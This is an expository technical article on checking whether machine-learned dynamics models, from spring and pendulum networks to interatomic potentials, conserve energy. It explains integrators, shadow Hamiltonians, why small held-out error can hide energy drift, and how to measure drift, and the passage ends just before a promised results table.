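# Testing learned physics models for energy conservation and time-reversibility

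## Learned dynamics models, conserved energy and numerical integrators

A learned dynamics model is a model, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to data and use to compute the motion of a physical system, such as a pendulum, a group of planets or a box of liquid water. Researchers usually check such a model by its held-out error, which is its average prediction error on data of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. An isolated mechanical system also obeys exact laws, the best known being that its total energy stays constant. A model can have a small held-out error and still break that law. The predicted energy may rise or fall slightly at every step, until the motion is impossible for an isolated system.

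Most of what people know about detecting violations of energy conservation comes from small textbook systems, where a formula gives the right answer, and from molecular dynamics, which simulates matter by computing the motion of its atoms. Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026), in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, note that energy conservation is a traditional quality measure for molecular dynamics. The measure and most of the theory behind it are older than the neural networks now used in these simulations.

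### The spring and its energy

The state of a mass on a frictionless spring is the pair (x, p), where x is the displacement from the rest position and p is the momentum, which is mass times velocity v. The state determines all later motion. This example uses units in which the mass and the spring's stiffness both equal 1, so p equals v. For N atoms in three dimensions, the state consists of 3N position coordinates and 3N momenta.

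The Hamiltonian is the function of positions and momenta that gives the energy of the system. For the spring it is

$$H(x,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2,$$

kinetic energy plus the energy stored in the spring. The same function generates the motion, through Hamilton's equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} = p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = -x.$$

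The left equation sets the rate of change of position equal to the velocity. The right one is Newton's law with a restoring force of −x. For atoms, the stored energy is a complicated function V of all their positions, and the force on each atom is the negative gradient of V with respect to that atom's coordinates.

That energy stays constant takes two lines. By the chain rule, and then by Hamilton's equations,

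$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dt} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt}$$

$$= \frac{\partial H}{\partial x}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = 0.$$

The argument works for any H that does not itself change with time, so it covers planets and atoms as well as the spring. For the spring, x² + p² is constant, so the state moves around a circle in the (x, p) plane once every 2π units of time. A spurious gain of energy makes the state spiral outward, and a spurious loss makes it spiral inward.

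### Three kinds of learned model

The most direct way to learn such motion is to train a network that takes in a state and outputs its rates of change, dx/dt and dp/dt. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a plain network of this kind on the spring, using 25 short noisy trajectories. Training minimises the distance between the predicted and true rates over the states in the data. Where the true rates had no formula, Greydanus et al. estimated them from the differences between neighbouring observations. To produce a motion, the user passes the network's output to a numerical integrator, a rule that turns rates into small finite steps.

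The same paper proposed an alternative, the Hamiltonian neural network. It outputs a single number, a learned H, and differentiates H to get the rates, as in Hamilton's equations. The training target is the same, but the network can represent a different set of motions.

With atoms it is common to learn only the forces, since the rest of Hamilton's equations is known: momentum divided by mass gives the rate of change of position. An interatomic potential is a model that gives the energy of a set of atoms and, from its slope, the forces on them. The reference values usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method for the quantum mechanics of electrons. *Node-Equivariant Message Passing* is one of many papers that train on a weighted sum of squared errors; *Node-Equivariant Message Passing for Efficient and Accurate Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025)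 gives it, for each structure in a training batch, as

$$\lambda_E\left(\frac{E - E^{\rm DFT}}{N}\right)^2 + \lambda_F\,\lVert \mathbf{F} - \mathbf{F}^{\rm DFT}\rVert^2 .$$

Here E is the predicted energy, N the number of atoms and **F** the list of predicted forces. The modeller chooses the two weights λ, and in most of that paper's runs the force weight falls from about 10 to 0.1 during training. *Transformer Atomic Cluster Expansion* (2026) describes energies as constraining the value of the learned energy surface and forces as constraining its derivatives. *PFT* (2026) describes a third term as typical for crystals. This term measures the error in the stress, which is the response of the energy to stretching or shearing the cell.

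Some models output forces directly, without first computing an energy. According to Behler and colleagues, these direct-force models are two to three times as fast but do not conserve energy. Either way, the forces go into an integrator.

The last kind of model needs no separate integrator. It learns to map positions and momenta directly to their values a fixed time later. *FlashMD* (Bigi, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2025) built such a map for atoms, with steps ten to a hundred times longer than those of an ordinary simulation. Its training minimises the errors in the new positions and momenta, plus a term for the error in energy. *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics* (Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti, 2025) generated its training pairs by running short trajectories with a small step. *Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps* (2026) uses a training objective that requires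 no trajectories. Its network learns the average rate of displacement over an interval, which becomes the ordinary velocity and force as the interval shrinks to zero.

The user can generate a long trajectory, called a rollout, from any of these models by repeatedly feeding the model's output back in as the next input. The losses above compare single predictions, not long rollouts, with reference values.

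### Two integrators on the spring

An integrator advances the state by a time step h, using the rates of change or the forces at one or more points. The simplest is explicit Euler, which assumes that the current rate holds for the whole step:

$$x_{\rm new} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\rm new} = v - hx.$$

Square both and add them. The cross terms cancel, leaving

$$x_{\rm new}^2 + v_{\rm new}^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+v^2).$$

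So every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.01, the energy grows by one part in ten thousand per step, and this growth compounds. After 10,000 steps, or about 16 swings of the spring, the energy has grown by a factor of 1.0001 to the power 10,000, which is about 2.7. A smaller step slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

In *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry*, Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017) simulated the Sun and the outer planets over 200,000 days. With the explicit Euler method, the planets spiralled outwards.

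Velocity Verlet, the standard integrator of molecular dynamics, splits the step differently. It changes the velocity for half a step, moves the position for a full step, then computes the force at the new position and finishes the change in velocity:

$$v_{1/2} = v - \tfrac{h}{2}x, \qquad x_{\rm new} = x + h\,v_{1/2}, \qquad v_{\rm new} = v_{1/2} - \tfrac{h}{2}x_{\rm new}.$$

The force at the end of one step serves again at the start of the next, so a long run costs about one force evaluation per step, the same as Euler. The result is very different. Working through the algebra shows that, for any h below 2, velocity Verlet keeps the quantity

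$$v^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{h^2}{4}\right)x^2$$

exactly constant, apart from rounding in the computer. This is not quite twice the energy, which is v² + x². The two differ by h²x²/4, and that difference rises and falls as the mass swings. The true energy therefore oscillates, and the size of the oscillation is the same after a million steps as after a hundred. The table follows both rules for 100 units of time, starting from x = 1 at rest.

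| Step size h | Number of steps | Explicit Euler: final energy divided by initial energy | Velocity Verlet: largest possible departure from initial energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 21,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0025% |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1.1 | 0.000025% |

An integrator can conserve energy well and still compute an inexact trajectory. Velocity Verlet runs slightly fast on the spring, so the computed mass gets ahead of the real one. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna, 2017) reports that with 32 steps per swing, the error in the state is 1% after one swing and 10% after ten, although the energy has not drifted.

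The step also has a hard limit, because velocity Verlet is unstable on the spring at h = 2 and above. With h = π, Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna found a relative error of about 46 after one swing and 4.68 × 10¹⁷ after ten. In a system with many vibrations, the fastest one sets the limit, even if its motion is of no interest. Their example has two oscillators, one a hundred times faster than the other and with a tiny amplitude. Accuracy alone would allow a step of about 0.2, but stability requires less than 0.02. The same problem arises in simulations of atoms. Chemical bonds vibrate quickly, so the step has to be around a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), while many processes of interest take vastly longer. Learned maps that jump over the whole interval are appealing for this reason, but, as Behler and colleagues observe, they move control of the integration error from the numerical solver to the model.

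### The shadow Hamiltonian

The quantity that velocity Verlet conserves on the spring is, up to a constant factor, the Hamiltonian of a slightly different spring. The computed points lie exactly on that other spring's trajectory, an ellipse very close to the true circle. Numerical analysts call this altered energy function a shadow Hamiltonian. The integrator conserves it exactly in this simple case and almost exactly in general.

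Velocity Verlet has one because it shares two properties with exact mechanical motion, both of which explicit Euler lacks. It is time-reversible, so if all velocities are reversed and the simulation continues, the system retraces its path. It is also symplectic, which means each step preserves the element of area that links positions with momenta.

For systems more complicated than the spring, the shadow Hamiltonian is an approximation, but a very good one. Gauckler and colleagues review the theorem that a symplectic integrator keeps the true energy within a narrow band for a time that grows exponentially as the step shrinks. For velocity Verlet, the width of the band is proportional to h². The theorem requires the trajectory to stay in a bounded region and the step to be short compared with the fastest motion. The step must also be constant, since the usual schemes for adjusting it during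 a run destroy the benefit. Blanes, Casas and Murua (2024) point out in *Splitting methods for differential equations* that the energy error of other integrators usually grows in proportion to time. In their own test of symplectic methods on a pendulum, the energy error stayed bounded throughout a run of about 80 swings.

A change in energy is therefore not by itself a sign of failure. Energy fluctuation is a bounded oscillation of the total energy around a fixed mean, and every sound integrator produces some. Energy drift is a lasting trend, up or down. In *Path Integral Methods in Atomistic Modelling*, Ceriotti, Manolopoulos and colleagues (2021) show both in simulations of liquid water at room temperature with the velocity Verlet integrator. With short time steps, the total energy fluctuated around a constant value, and the fluctuations became smaller as the step was shortened. The energy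 drifted when the step was too long. They add that some drift is common over longer times even with a reasonable step, so the question is often how much drift there is and what causes it.

The natural test of energy conservation is a constant-energy simulation, called NVE because the number of particles, the volume and the energy are all fixed. It has no thermostat. A thermostat adds or removes energy to hold the temperature steady, so it can hide a spurious energy gain. Bigi and colleagues note in the *FlashMD* paper that the other types of simulation all build on the constant-energy integrator, so its errors carry over to them. This matters because most production runs use a thermostat and laboratory experiments rarely match constant-energy conditions.

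Drift in a rollout can come from the integrator or from the model, and the two have the same mathematical form. To a good approximation, explicit Euler on the spring follows the exact motion of altered equations,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v + \tfrac{h}{2}x, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -x + \tfrac{h}{2}v.$$

At h = 0.01 the extra terms amount to half a percent of the true rate of change, and they point outwards. A learned rate of change is also a slightly altered set of equations, whichever integrator is used. Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna point out that small alterations to the spring's equations generically turn its closed orbits into spirals, unless the altered equations still come from a Hamiltonian. The plain network of Greydanus and colleagues produced a rollout that spiralled inwards, even though the spring had no friction. They used a Runge-Kutta integrator, a more accurate relative of Euler's rule,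 with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹, so the integrator had almost no effect on the result.

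## What held-out error measures and what it leaves out

The case for trusting a small held-out error is that a model that gets unseen data right has learned the physics, so it will also simulate well. This relies on four assumptions:

1. The states in the test set are like the states the model will reach in a rollout.
2. If the error over one step is small, the error over many steps is small too.
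3. Only the size of an error matters, so an average of sizes is a fair summary.
4. The score counts each kind of motion in proportion to its importance.

Each of these can fail, so a small held-out error doesn't show that a model is sound, though a large one is still evidence against the model.

### A spring with slight negative friction

Take the frictionless spring again, x'' = −x, and suppose that a network has learned

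$$x'' = -x + \varepsilon v, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.001.$$

The extra term is friction with the wrong sign, because it pushes the mass in the direction it is already moving. The error averages 0.1% of the true force, which would be an excellent score.

The position error is also small at first. For a swing of amplitude 1, the speed is at most about 1, so the spurious push is at most about 0.001. A constant push of that strength would shift the mass by ½ × 0.001 × 1² = 0.0005 in one time unit, about a sixth of a swing, and the spring would reduce that shift. The position error over one time unit is therefore below 0.001.

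The energy E = ½v² + ½x² changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = v\,x'' + x\,v = v(-x+\varepsilon v) + xv = \varepsilon v^2.$$

This is never negative. Over a full swing, v² averages to E because half the energy is kinetic on average, so E grows roughly as exp(εt). It reaches 2.7 times its initial value at t = 1,000 and about 22,000 times at t = 10,000. The integrator does not cause this growth, because these are exact solutions of the learned equation.

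A model that learns x'' = −x + εx instead has the same average force error of 0.1%, because its spring is 0.1% too soft. It oscillates slightly too slowly, but it conserves ½v² + ½(1 − ε)x², so the true energy never changes by more than 0.1%.

| Time | Negative friction: energy divided by initial energy | Negative friction: largest position error so far | Soft spring: largest energy error | Soft spring: largest position error so far |
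|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | below 0.001 | 0.1% | below 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.65 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 147 | 0.1% | 2 |

Both models have the same held-out force error and, for the first hundred time units, the same position error, so only their energy distinguishes them.

The εv term depends on velocity, so the example represents a network that predicts rates of change from the whole state. An interatomic potential takes only positions as input, so its errors must take a different form.

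### States outside the test set

Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, but during a rollout the network's inputs are its own earlier predictions. In the example, the amplitude has grown by 65% by t = 1,000. If the training data covered only smaller swings, the network is extrapolating at that point, and its test score doesn't measure its accuracy there. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on simulating granular materials, describes the same gradual shift away from the training distribution.

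Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove that a learned energy function can have very small average errors and still produce badly wrong simulations. One proof concerns an idealised crystal in which every atom vibrates in its own identical well. The learned function matches the true one almost everywhere the crystal spends its time, but has an extra basin elsewhere. Because the true crystal almost never enters that basin, the average energy and force errors shrink exponentially as the number of atoms grows. But a simulation that starts in the basin stays there for an exponentially long time, and almost all the configurations it samples are wrong. A second theorem extends this result to models that fit their training data exactly, in simulations that start from a training configuration.

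Ananth and Yue show that the training loss does not rule out such failures, but they say that these worst cases do not imply that any particular potential fails. Their constructed model also derives its forces from an energy, so it would pass a test of energy conservation while sampling the wrong states.

### From one step to many

*SJEPA* (2026) gives a bound that separates the two things that determine rollout error. Suppose that the one-step error is at most δ everywhere, and that one step of the model stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor L. Starting from an exact state, the error after h steps is then at most

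$$\delta\,\frac{L^h-1}{L-1},$$

or hδ if L = 1. With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.02 for L = 0.95, 0.1 for L = 1 and 2.6 for L = 1.05. A one-step test gives an estimate of δ, and only of its average. It gives no information about L.

The ranking of two models can even reverse between short and long predictions. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published neural simulator of a four-legged robot and held out each of ten recorded episodes in turn. The network trained on its own rollouts had a smaller error at 368 steps on all ten episodes than the network trained to predict one step ahead, but the one-step network was more accurate at one step. When Singh deleted the smallest 30% of the network's weights, it kept 90% of its skill (its advantage over predicting no change) at one step but 39% at 100 steps. A motor-driven robot is not an isolated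 system, so these results are not evidence about energy, but the same assumption fails.

### Errors that always have the same sign

The usual scores square each error or take its absolute value, which discards the sign. Energy adds up with the sign included. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, write the rate at which the true energy changes when atoms move under learned forces as

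$$\frac{dH_{\rm ref}}{dt} = \sum_i \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\left(\mathbf{F}_i^{\rm model}-\mathbf{F}_i^{\rm ref}\right).$$

Here **v**ᵢ is the velocity of atom i, and "ref" marks the reference energy and forces. Only the part of the force error along the direction of motion does work. The negative-friction error lies entirely along that direction and always does positive work. The soft-spring error does work at a rate proportional to xv, which changes sign every quarter swing, so the work cancels. Errors with random signs also mostly cancel. After 10,000 steps they typically add up to about 100 times the error of one step, compared with 10,000 times for errors that share a sign.

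A larger force error can do less work on the atoms, depending on the direction in which they move. Kang and colleagues simulated a 474-atom boundary between lithium and a battery electrolyte, starting each run from the same structure and kinetic energy but with the atoms moving in different directions. After 0.25 femtoseconds, one run had an 11.6% larger maximum force error than another, but the error had done 36.1% less work. They followed the runs for only one femtosecond, so the result is about how errors begin.

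Their experiment with a simple oscillator covers longer runs. The learned spring had the wrong stiffness, and a controller triggered reference calculations to keep the force error within a preset limit. The error stayed within that limit in all 29,647 intervals between calculations, but the true energy still rose by an average of 52% over 16 runs. The integrator contributed none of this increase.

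### Fast motions dominate the score

In a liquid, the bonds inside each molecule vibrate quickly while whole molecules move past each other slowly. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, point out that a squared-force loss puts most of its weight on the fast vibrations. To a first approximation, each motion is a spring with mass m and frequency ω. At temperature T its mean squared displacement is k_BT/(mω²), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and its force is −mω² times the displacement. So

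$$\langle V\rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}k_BT, \qquad \langle f^2\rangle = m\,\omega^2\,k_BT.$$

Every motion has the same average potential energy, but the mean squared force grows with the square of the frequency. A vibration 100 times as fast as another therefore contributes 10,000 times as much to the mean squared force. In a system with one of each, a model that omitted the slow vibration's force would have a relative force error of only 1%.

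In the water data that Bigi and colleagues used, the typical total force on a molecule is 0.97 electronvolts per ångström and the typical force within molecules is 3.93, so their squares differ by a factor of about 16. They call the analysis very crude, and an energy term in the loss restores some of the balance. But simulations are often run to study slow collective motions. An error of the εv kind also heats these motions as quickly as it heats fast motions of equal mass, because both have the same average speed at a given temperature.

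### Two early studies

Experiments showed the gap well before most of this analysis. In 2019 Greydanus and colleagues compared their Hamiltonian network with a plain network on three frictionless systems and a real pendulum, which has friction. For the spring, they drew starting energies between 0.2 and 1. For the frictionless pendulum, they chose energies between 1.3 and 2.3, where a pendulum stops behaving like a spring. The third frictionless system was a pair of bodies in near-circular orbits, with 200 trajectories of 50 observations each. To measure energy error, they ran each model forward from a random test point and took the mean squared difference between the model's energy and the true energy.

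| System | Test loss, plain network | Test loss, Hamiltonian network | Energy error, plain network | Energy error, Hamiltonian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.00038 |
| Pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Two bodies | 0.000030 | 0.0000028 | 0.063 | 0.000039 |

The spring is the clearest case. The test losses agree within their uncertainty, but the energy errors differ by a factor of about 450. The plain network's mean squared energy error of 0.17 means that its energy was typically off by about 0.4, which is comparable to the energy itself. The test losses are probably similar because they consist mostly of the noise that Greydanus and colleagues added to the data, and noise of that size would hide a small systematic error.

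The other two rows are weaker evidence. On the pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's energy error is lower by less than a factor of two. On the two-body problem, its test loss was ten times lower and its energy error about 1,600 times lower, so comparing test losses would have identified the better model but understated its advantage in energy conservation. The plain network's orbit had completely diverged from the true one after one revolution.

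Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, asked the same question about atoms. They trained nine models of interatomic forces and ran simulations with each. For liquid water they ran five simulations of 500 picoseconds (a picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds) per model, and counted a run as unstable once the spacing of the atoms departed too far from the reference. They also computed the diffusivity, which measures how fast molecules wander, wherever a run lasted long enough. These are six of the nine models, each trained on the medium-sized dataset:

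| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Average stable time (of 500 ps) | Error in diffusivity (true value 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | run too short |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | run too short |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 1.90 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the smallest force error of the nine models, but its simulation stayed stable for only a twentieth of the run. Neither a shorter time step nor more training data of the same kind fixed the instability. SphereNet had the largest force error and never became unstable, but its diffusivity was almost entirely wrong, so stability alone is also weak evidence that a model is accurate. When Fu and colleagues examined individual collapses, they found that a few atoms had moved into an unphysical arrangement outside the training data. The model then predicted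 enormous forces there, and the damage quickly spread to the whole system.

The study used thermostats in all its simulations except those in one constant-energy comparison, so it is not a test of energy conservation. In that comparison, GemNet-T, which derives its forces from an energy, conserved energy. Force error did have some value as a measure. NequIP did well on both measures in water, and for a lithium-conducting solid, lower force errors generally went with lower errors in diffusivity.

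Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *E2Former-V3* (2026) treats it as settled that a potential with lower average force error is not necessarily more usable in dynamics. In the water study by Bigi and colleagues, a direct-force model's test error was only about 30% higher than that of its energy-based counterpart. But in a constant-energy simulation, the direct-force model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, while with the energy-based model the water's temperature only fluctuated.

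Other evidence suggests that held-out error can indicate how much a model's energy will drift. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that a fully trained potential for silicon drifted by thousandths of a millielectronvolt per atom per picosecond, while an undertrained copy of the same network drifted more than a hundred times as fast. Across its potentials for different elements, the drift that remained in one group of metals tracked their higher force errors. These findings are consistent with the other results if force error predicts drift fairly well within one architecture but poorly between architectures, although even models with equal test errors can drift at different rates.

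### Chaos and large late errors

Pointwise error, the distance between the predicted and true states at a given moment, can also be large for a good model. By t = 6,300, the soft spring is half a cycle out of phase with the true motion, so its position error is as large as it can get, but its energy is still correct.

In a chaotic system this happens to every model. Small differences grow roughly as exp(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time. For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, λ is about 0.9. If two computers solve the exact Lorenz equations from starting points that differ by a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶, their solutions are unrelated after about 40 time units, even though both models are perfect. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that mean squared error becomes meaningless after some finite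 time in such systems, and suggest comparing long-run statistics instead.

Those statistics can still reveal a bad model. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained a network on the Lorenz system to an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but its long-run trajectory looked unlike almost any true one. They then trained a similar network to also match the derivatives of the dynamics. The two networks predicted the rates of change about equally well, but a standard distance between the model's long-run distribution and the true one was 19.0 for the first network and 0.68 for the second.

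Chaos does not excuse energy drift. Two trajectories of an isolated system can separate completely, and each still keeps the energy it started with.

### Would a longer test rollout be enough?

Researchers should test on longer rollouts, which is how Greydanus and colleagues caught the plain network's failure on the spring. But a somewhat longer window may reveal little about whether a model is fit for its purpose. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the robot simulator, and all of them predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead. When Singh trained walking controllers in these copies, 13 of the 18 produced controllers that failed, while the original produced ones that walked.

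Comparing predicted and true trajectories over much longer times has other limits. For atoms, each step of the true trajectory needs a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computation. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) notes that in a chaotic system the comparison becomes meaningless after a few Lyapunov times. A slow drift may take far longer than that to show.

Position error can mislead even when the true trajectory is available, as it does for the two altered springs at t = 100. *LeHami* (2026) includes a baseline for a mass on a spring that repeats the starting position at every step. Its error is zero after one full period, which is 63 steps in that experiment, so this motionless forecast would get a perfect score on a test that ended there.

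A long rollout is more useful when the researcher measures a quantity whose correct value is known without the true trajectory. In an isolated system, the total energy should equal its starting value however long the run, so the length of the test is limited only by the compute needed to run the model. The result still applies only to the starting points and times tested. Some of the simulations that Fu and colleagues examined ran stably for a long period and then collapsed abruptly.

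## Energy drift and which energy is being checked

To measure energy drift, a researcher computes the total energy of the predicted state at regular times along a rollout and fits a straight line to the values by least squares. With energies E₁ to E_K at times t₁ to t_K, and bars for averages, the slope b and the scatter s around the line are

$$b=\frac{\sum_k (t_k-\bar t)(E_k-\bar E)}{\sum_k (t_k-\bar t)^2},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-2}\sum_k \big(E_k-\bar E-b\,(t_k-\bar t)\big)^2}.$$

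When a line is fitted to energy over time, its slope measures drift and the scatter around it measures fluctuation. Even a sound integrator produces some fluctuation, so the two should be reported separately. In simulations of atoms, researchers divide both by the number of atoms and give the slope in millielectronvolts (meV) per atom per picosecond or nanosecond.

The slope is easier to interpret as a heating rate. If atoms vibrate roughly like springs, warming them by one degree takes about 0.26 meV per atom. *UBio-MolFM* (2026), which describes a potential for large biological molecules, defines its drift rate as the slope of such a fit and reports about 0.18 meV per atom per nanosecond, or less than one degree per nanosecond. The direct-force water simulation of Bigi and colleagues heated by 7 degrees per picosecond, about 10,000 times as fast.

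### Horizon, step size, precision and starting states

Fluctuation can look like drift in a short run. If the energy oscillates with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, a line fitted over a time T of several oscillations can have a slope of up to about 12A/(ωT²) even when there is no drift. Doubling T cuts this maximum to a quarter.

*Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics* (2026) reports energy drift over two time spans in a simulation of 384 water atoms. Over the first 10 picoseconds, energy drifted at 0.0070 meV per atom per picosecond, for a total of 0.07 meV per atom, which is less than the fluctuation of 0.085. Over 100 picoseconds, the rate was 0.0031, for a total of 0.31 meV per atom, which is more than the fluctuation. Measuring only the first 10 picoseconds would overstate the 100-picosecond rate by more than a factor of two.

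A much shorter run can only rule out rapid heating. In *EquiFiLM*, Sahel-Schackis, Nomura and colleagues (2026) tested a model of charged water for 1.5 picoseconds after switching off the thermostat. The mean drift was 0.004 meV per atom at one charge and 0.010 at another, inside a band about 0.18 wide. But a steady gain of 0.010 meV every 1.5 picoseconds would be nearly 7 meV per nanosecond, almost 40 times the *UBio-MolFM* rate. Leaving out the initial settling period also helps. *BranchIP* (2026) runs for 100 picoseconds and measures drift from the energy at 10 picoseconds.

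The test should use the step size intended for production runs and a smaller one for comparison. With velocity Verlet, the energy fluctuation is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step should cut the fluctuation to a quarter. *Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations* uses this ratio as a test, and a different ratio points to a fault in the simulation. The Python package *physical_validation* includes a test of integrator precision. If the energy drifts at the same rate with the smaller step, the finite step size is probably not the cause.

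Numerical precision matters too, both in the forces and in the recorded energy. A single-precision number has about seven significant digits, so it can store an energy near −100,000 eV only to the nearest 0.008 eV. In a small box, that rounding can exceed the drift the researcher is looking for.

One starting state is rarely enough to measure energy drift. *E2Former-V3* reports 18 constant-energy runs of 100 picoseconds on water, covering two versions of the model, three temperatures and three random seeds, and shows how much the slope varied between seeds. If the slope is positive for some seeds and negative for others, the runs are not good evidence of a trend. The starting energy can also change the result. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) sorted their pendulum test trajectories by energy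 and found that a plain network's energy error was 4.3 times as large in the highest third as in the lowest.

### The true energy, the learned energy and a separate energy output

For a pendulum, a formula gives the true energy of any predicted state. For atoms, the reference energy of each recorded state requires a quantum-mechanical calculation, so most constant-energy tests instead check a different quantity, the sum of the kinetic energy and the model's own potential energy. Some direct-force models add a third quantity, the energy predicted by a separate output, or energy head, that isn't used to compute the forces.

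Suppose that the atoms move exactly as the model's forces **F** dictate, with no integration error. The three energies then change at these rates:

| Energy tracked | Rate of change | What a lasting drift indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic plus reference potential energy (true energy) | Σ **v**·(**F** − **F**_ref) | The force errors do net work |
| Kinetic plus learned potential energy, with forces derived from it | 0 | A numerical problem, such as too long a step or rounding |
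| Kinetic plus the output of a separate energy head | Σ **v**·(**F** + ∇V_head) | The forces disagree with the slope of the energy output |

A constant learned energy is therefore not evidence that the forces are accurate. A learned spring that is 10% too soft conserves its own energy as exactly as one that is 0.1% too soft, but with the softer spring, the true energy oscillates by up to 10%. The drift rates above for atomic models all track the learned energy, so they are useful checks on the simulation but don't measure how far the true energy has moved.

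A model with a separate energy head can fail a conservation test even when its motion is correct. Suppose the model applies exactly the right spring force, −x, but the head's potential energy output is 5% too high. The sum of the kinetic energy and the head's output then rises and falls with every oscillation.

Researchers can still check the true energy of atoms with a moderate amount of computation by running reference calculations on a few dozen states spread along the rollout, far fewer than a true trajectory would require. This works for every kind of model.

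### Why a Hamiltonian network may not conserve the true energy

By the same chain-rule argument as for the spring, a Hamiltonian network keeps its learned energy Ĥ constant, apart from integration error. Now write D = Ĥ − H for the gap between the learned and true energies, and z for the state. Because Ĥ has the same value at the start and at time T,

$$H(z_T)-H(z_0)=D(z_0)-D(z_T).$$

A constant gap does no harm. The true energy changes only if the gap differs between the two states.

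Training does not control the gap directly, because the loss compares rates of change, which depend only on the gradients of Ĥ and H. A small gradient error can add up over a distance. If D has a slope of 0.001 everywhere in one direction, it changes by 1 over a distance of 1,000. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, use this argument to reject the common assumption that a Hamiltonian network with a good fit must nearly conserve the true energy.

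The argument is weaker when the motion stays in a bounded region. Suppose the gradient error is at most δ everywhere in a convex region of diameter ℓ. Then D can differ by at most δℓ between any two states in the region, so the true energy never changes by more than δℓ, however long the rollout. Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021), in *KAM Theory Meets Statistical Learning Theory*, prove a version that starts from an average gradient error. Their proof requires a bounded region, training data with non-zero density everywhere in it, and a loss that penalises large errors heavily, by raising the error to a power greater than the number of positions and momenta combined. They note that with the usual squared error, the loss has to be very small if the system has many coordinates.

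So the objection is weak for a single pendulum with plenty of data, but much stronger for large systems, sparsely sampled regions and rollouts that leave the training region.

### Gruver and colleagues' comparison

Gruver and colleagues also tested the common assumption experimentally. They used chain pendulums, which have several rigid links described by angles, and spring pendulums, whose links are springs. Both systems conserve energy exactly. They trained Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs. A neural ODE is an unconstrained network that predicts the rate of change and is trained by matching integrated trajectories. They tested the models on rollouts 20 times as long as the training trajectories.

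The Hamiltonian networks had lower rollout errors than the neural ODEs. But when Gruver and colleagues plotted the error in the true energy against the rollout error, both kinds of model were scattered around the same line, so at a given rollout error their energy errors differed little. For both kinds, the energy error grew about linearly with time and was much larger than the solver's numerical error. Gruver and colleagues attribute most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage to a simpler feature, that position changes only through velocity. When they built that into the neural ODEs, most of the difference in rollout error disappeared.

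They also derive a bound that holds for any learned rate of change. The true rate of change leaves H constant, so only the error e(z) in the learned rate can alter it:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\nabla H\cdot e,\qquad |H(z_T)-H(z_0)|\le T\,\delta\,G.$$

Here δ and G are the largest sizes of e and the gradient of H, respectively, over a bounded region of states. The bound assumes that the rollout stays in that region. This assumption matters for the spring with slight negative friction. Its energy grows almost linearly until about t = 100, but the rising amplitude keeps increasing both δ and G, so the energy later grows faster than linearly.

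The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not imply that a Hamiltonian network's energy error must grow linearly. In a bounded region where the gradient error is uniformly small, the energy error is also limited by δℓ, so it cannot grow indefinitely.

### Does an energy test add anything to a long rollout?

If rollout error predicts energy error, a researcher who has already compared long rollouts with the truth learns little by also checking the energy. This is a serious objection to energy tests, and the older comparisons do not rule it out. For example, the plain spring network of Greydanus and colleagues did worse on both trajectory and energy.

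Kemunto and colleagues provide the best evidence against it. They trained a Hamiltonian network and a plain network of almost the same size on the same pendulum data, and ran both with the same Runge-Kutta integrator at a step of 0.01. The two networks' mean squared errors in the predicted rates of change were within a factor of 1.8 of each other. The table gives averages over five training seeds, and its energy error is the largest departure of the true energy up to that time.

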